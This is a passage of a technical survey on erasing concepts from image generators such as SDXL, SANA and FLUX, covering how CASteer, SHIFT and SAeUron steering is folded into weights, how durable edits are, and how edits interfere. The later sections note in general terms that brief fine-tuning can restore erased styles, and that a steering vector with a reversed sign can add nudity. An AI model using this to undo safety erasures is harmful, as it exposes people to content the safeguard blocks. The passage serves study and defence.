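Gaintseva and colleagues describe how to build CASteer into the weights of SDXL and SANA. They compute the steering directions on the distilled versions of these generators, SDXL-Turbo and SANA-Sprint, in a single denoising step. This gives one direction f per layer, which they reuse at every step of the full model. They describe the last operation in each cross-attention layer as a matrix multiplication without an offset, so they only have to multiply the layer's final matrix by I − ffᵀ.

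The printed formula uses a β of 1, although the main experiments use 2. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) note in *MidSteer* that both versions can be folded into the weights. With β at 1, the edited layer can no longer output anything along f, but with β at 2 it outputs the same component with the opposite sign, so the file still contains all the information in the original matrix.

A folded model does the same computation as ungated steering with the same directions, apart from rounding, so it should produce the same images. Folding prevents the developer from using the gate or a separate direction for each step. The table shows how removing the gate worsens results on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where CASteer still used separate directions for each step.

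| Measure | No erasure | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity detections on I2P | 646 | 7 | 12 |
| I2P images classed as inappropriate (%) | 48.9 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| FID on COCO | 14.04 | 13.02 | 13.28 |
| CLIP score on COCO | 31.34 | 31.09 | 30.69 |
| Van Gogh's style recognised after its erasure (%) | 95 | 25 | 35 |
| Other famous artists' styles recognised (%) | 95 | 86 | 88 |
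| Kelly McKernan's style recognised after its erasure (%) | 80 | 5 | 5 |
| Other modern artists' styles recognised (%) | 83 | 81 | 80 |

Removing the gate weakens the erasure somewhat and hardly affects the other styles. The earlier SANA result (9 nudity detections without the gate and 2 with it) is probably the most relevant to a folded model, because its directions come from SANA-Sprint and so are the same at every step.

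*MidSteer* also suggests a way to make ungated edits gentler. It proves that CASteer's projection with a β of 1 is a special case of LEACE, Belrose and colleagues' method for removing a concept from a model's activations. LEACE replaces each activation c with Ac + k, where the matrix A and offset k are chosen to change the activations as little as possible while removing any correlation with the presence of the concept. CASteer's projection is the best choice only if the activations average zero, vary equally in every dimension and have no correlations between dimensions.

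Real activations may not meet these conditions. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the component along f averages 6 with the concept and 2 without it. CASteer's projection sets it to 0 either way, which may be a value the generator rarely produces. If this component varies independently of the others, LEACE instead sets it to its overall average, which is 4 if half of the sample prompts contain the concept and 2.4 if one in ten does. LEACE's map still folds into the layer, with W′ = AW and b′ = Ab + k.

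But removing the correlation only guarantees that a linear predictor can't detect the concept. The generator's later layers are nonlinear, so they may still use remaining traces of the concept to generate it.

### How durable are edited weights?

Once an edit is part of the weights, a user can't remove it by leaving out a piece of code, but further training can undo it. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), brief training restored Van Gogh's style in most of the edited models, including those edited with ESD, UCE and the paper's own method, while AdvUnlearn kept most of its erasure. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also found that only some edits survived further training.

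A steering direction folded into the weights may be no more durable. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* examines projections folded into a language model's weights. Its subtitle, "Behavioural Recovery Without Weight-Edit Reversal", indicates that fine-tuning brought the behaviour back while the edit stayed in place. The model had presumably learned another way to produce the behaviour. An image generator might do the same, since deleting an object's features in one block already tends to leave the object in the picture.

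Weight editing still has an advantage for public models. Undoing the edit takes training data, computing time and some skill, whereas leaving out separate steering code takes almost no effort. The extra effort probably deters casual users, but it won't stop someone determined to restore the concept.

### Edits that a host can undo

A company that runs the generator itself benefits from keeping the erasure separate from the weights. Wu and colleagues list takedown requests, new regulations and safety audits as reasons to remove content from a generator. These reasons arise at different times, and some will stop applying. For example, an artist who asked the company to block her style might later license it to them.

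With steering, a company can undo an edit by deleting that edit's vectors. If it had instead fine-tuned the model ten times in a row and wanted to undo only the third edit, it would probably have to go back to the copy from before that edit and repeat the seven that followed. Wu and colleagues add that steering lets an operator combine edits without moving the parameters further from the original each time. One copy of the weights can also serve customers with different rules, such as a children's app that blocks nudity and a medical publisher that needs it.

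Steering also takes less storage than fine-tuning a full copy of the model for each concept. At 16-bit precision, the 12 billion parameters of FLUX.1 take up 24 GB, about as much as SHIFT's data for 100 concepts, so 100 fine-tuned copies would take up about 100 times as much as that data. But some weight-editing methods, including EraseAnything, train LoRA updates, which are also small and which an operator can switch on and off. Compared with these methods, steering mainly saves the training.

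Combining edits also takes care, because one erasure can partly undo another. Suppose the directions f₁ and f₂ belong to two similar concepts and have a cosine similarity of 0.9, about the average among SHIFT's unsafe categories. Take an activation equal to f₁ and apply CASteer's ungated rule for each concept in turn, with β at 2. The first edit turns f₁ into −f₁. This has a component of −0.9 along f₂, so the second edit turns it into −f₁ + 1.8f₂. The component along f₁ is now −1 + 1.62 = 0.62, so the second edit has brought back more than half of the first concept.

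CASteer's gate prevents this by ignoring negative components. For ungated steering, Gaintseva and colleagues suggest first making the directions perpendicular to each other or averaging them into one. Either way, the edits are no longer fully independent, so removing one may mean recomputing the others.

Steering is also easier for an operator to check than fine-tuned weights. If a user complains that a harmless prompt produced an odd picture, the operator can check how far SHIFT's gates opened. On everyday COCO captions, the gate based on the concept's name stayed fully closed for 43.9% to 77.0% of prompts, depending on the category of unsafe content. With SAeUron, an operator can inspect the selected features before using them and might notice that one responds to both cats and dogs.

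These advantages follow from how the methods work, and the evidence for them comes from benchmarks, not live services. Wu and colleagues call concept erasure "a key step in deploying T2I models responsibly", but they don't name a service that uses activation steering.

### The same direction with a plus sign

A direction that removes a concept can also add it. SHIFT subtracts its vectors to erase a concept and adds the same vectors to insert one. Konovalova and colleagues present this as a useful feature and demonstrate it by adding smiles to faces. Cywiński and Deja warn in their impact statement that people could misuse SAeUron to promote the content it was designed to block.

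The harm a reversed sign can do depends on the steering rule. CASteer's shift is proportional to the component already present, so with a plus sign it strengthens a concept but can't introduce one that is absent. With f = (1, 0), for example, the activation (0, 4) stays the same whatever the sign. SHIFT moves the activation by an amount that doesn't depend on that component, so without its gates it would change (0, 4) to (α, 4) and could add the concept to a picture that lacked it.

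A developer who publishes nudity vectors alongside an open model gives users a safeguard that they can leave out or reverse to add nudity. Publishing the vectors adds only modest risk, because anyone with the weights can compute similar ones in minutes. A trained autoencoder saves users much more work. A hosted service can avoid the problem by keeping the vectors and autoencoder on its own servers.
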